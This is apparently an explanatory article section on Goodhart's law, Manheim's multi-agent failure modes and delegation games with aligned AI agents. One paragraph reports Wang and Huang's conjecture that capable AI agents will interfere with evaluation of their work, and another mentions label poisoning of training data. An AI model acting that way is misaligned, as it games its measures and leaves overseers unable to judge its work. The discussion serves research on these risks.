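| Tools | Share of qualities measured | Loss with a fixed reward per quality | Loss with a fixed total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 10% | 3.5% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.5% | 80% |

Measuring a small part of the work does little harm unless the designer attaches large rewards to that part. Wang and Huang count a single overall score as one measured quality, however well it reflects the work, but a score that matched the designer's own valuation would cause no distortion.

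### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. The forum post *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions* illustrates most of them with the example of height and skill at basketball.

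*Regressional* failures come from noise. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest person in a group is probably not the best player. If a measure is the sum of true quality and an equally variable random error, candidates who score 4 points above the mean are, on average, only 2 points above it in true quality. Choosing the highest scorer is still sensible, but the designer should expect that candidate's true quality to be lower than the score.

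*Extremal* failures occur when a relationship that holds in ordinary cases breaks down in extreme ones. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest man on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. *Causal* failures occur when the designer changes the measure without affecting the goal, like someone who practices basketball to grow taller.

*Adversarial* failures involve other agents with their own goals. According to a popular story, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

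A direct controller faces the first three problems in full, because they require only an optimizer and an imperfect measure. Extremal failures may even be worse under direct control, since the controller has more power to push the system into unfamiliar states.

Wang and Huang conjecture, but have not proved, that sufficiently capable AI agents will start making their work harder to evaluate. As an agent becomes more capable, it gains less and less from extra effort on the work itself, until interfering with the evaluation benefits it more. Beyond that point, a more capable agent could leave the designer worse off.

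### Five ways that agents can defeat one another's goals

Manheim extends this list to systems in which several agents each pursue their own measure. He describes five kinds of failure, and a direct controller would avoid only some of them.

*Accidental steering* happens when agents together push a system into a state that none of them anticipated. In 2011 two sellers' pricing programs raised the price of a biology book on Amazon to tens of millions of dollars. One program set its price at about 1.27 times its rival's, and the rival set its price just below that, so prices rose by about 27% each round. A controller that set both prices could have avoided this loop. But if a fishery collapses once the total catch passes some unknown limit, a controller that sets every boat's catch can cross the limit as easily as the boats could by themselves.

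*Coordination failure* occurs when agents get in one another's way despite having compatible goals. Scientists may all benefit from one another's research but still spend so much time competing for grants that they do less research. A controller that assigned the money directly would end the competition, though it would still have to find out which projects deserved funding.

In *adversarial optimization*, one agent exploits gaps in another's model. Some electricity markets use a program to set production and prices by known criteria. Plant owners can profit by planning maintenance around the program's response, and Manheim notes that the energy company Enron did this legally. The owners could exploit the program even though it controlled production, because they still controlled maintenance. A direct controller is safe only if it controls everything an opponent could use against it.

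*Input spoofing and filtering* means feeding an agent false evidence or hiding true evidence from it, as when a seller posts fake reviews. A direct controller is exposed to this whenever it relies on information from others, as when factory managers tell a planner they can produce less than they really can.

In *goal co-option*, an attacker changes an agent's goal or the data that define it. For example, changing the labels on a limited number of training examples can make a program much less accurate. Goal co-option is more dangerous under direct control, because an attacker who takes over the controller gains control of the whole system.

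Manheim's list mostly covers interactions between two parties, and in the earlier forum post he was unsure whether it was complete. One remedy he discusses is to optimize less hard, for instance by choosing at random among the most promising actions instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. This helps against accidents, but not against an opponent trying to exploit the agent.

### Agents that serve different people

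Even if every agent faithfully served its own user, the users might do badly as a group. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies games in which each person, or principal, hands all decisions to one AI agent. In its example, two self-driving cars each choose between a highway and a beach road. A car alone on the highway gets 6, and a car alone on the beach road gets 2. If both take the highway, each gets 3, and if both take the beach road, each gets 0.

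Suppose each car's goal exactly matches its passenger's. Each car does better on the highway whatever the other does, so both take it, for a total of 6. If one had taken the beach road, the total would have been 8. Aligning each car more closely with its passenger can't raise the total, because their goals already match.

The loss can be much larger. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* uses a prisoner's dilemma to show that perfectly aligned and rational agents can lose almost all the benefit of cooperation. For example, suppose each agent gets 0.99 if both cooperate and 0.01 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other agent gets 0. The only equilibrium is for both to defect.

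It isn't enough for the agents to want almost the same thing, either. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower number, but if the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. Their payoffs never differ by more than 4, and both would do well with 100 each. But each gains by slightly undercutting the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 2.

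Sourbut and colleagues measure four things separately: how well each agent's preferences match its principal's, how well each agent pursues its own preferences, how similar the agents' preferences are to one another, and how well the agents cooperate despite their differences. In simulations of small random games, raising any of these made the principals better off on average. The two measures of alignment mattered more than the two measures of ability, but Sourbut and colleagues attribute this partly to how easy it is to coordinate in small games.

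Even perfect scores for cooperation, ability and alignment with each principal don't guarantee the highest total for the principals. Suppose one option would give the first passenger 1 and the second nothing, while another would give the first nothing and the second 2. If the first car counts its passenger's gain as 3 instead of 1, its preferences still match its passenger's exactly. But two cars that cooperate to maximize their own total will choose the first option, for 3 instead of 2, even though the second would give the passengers a higher total. The result is efficient, because neither passenger could do better without making the other worse off, but it reflects weights that neither passenger chose.
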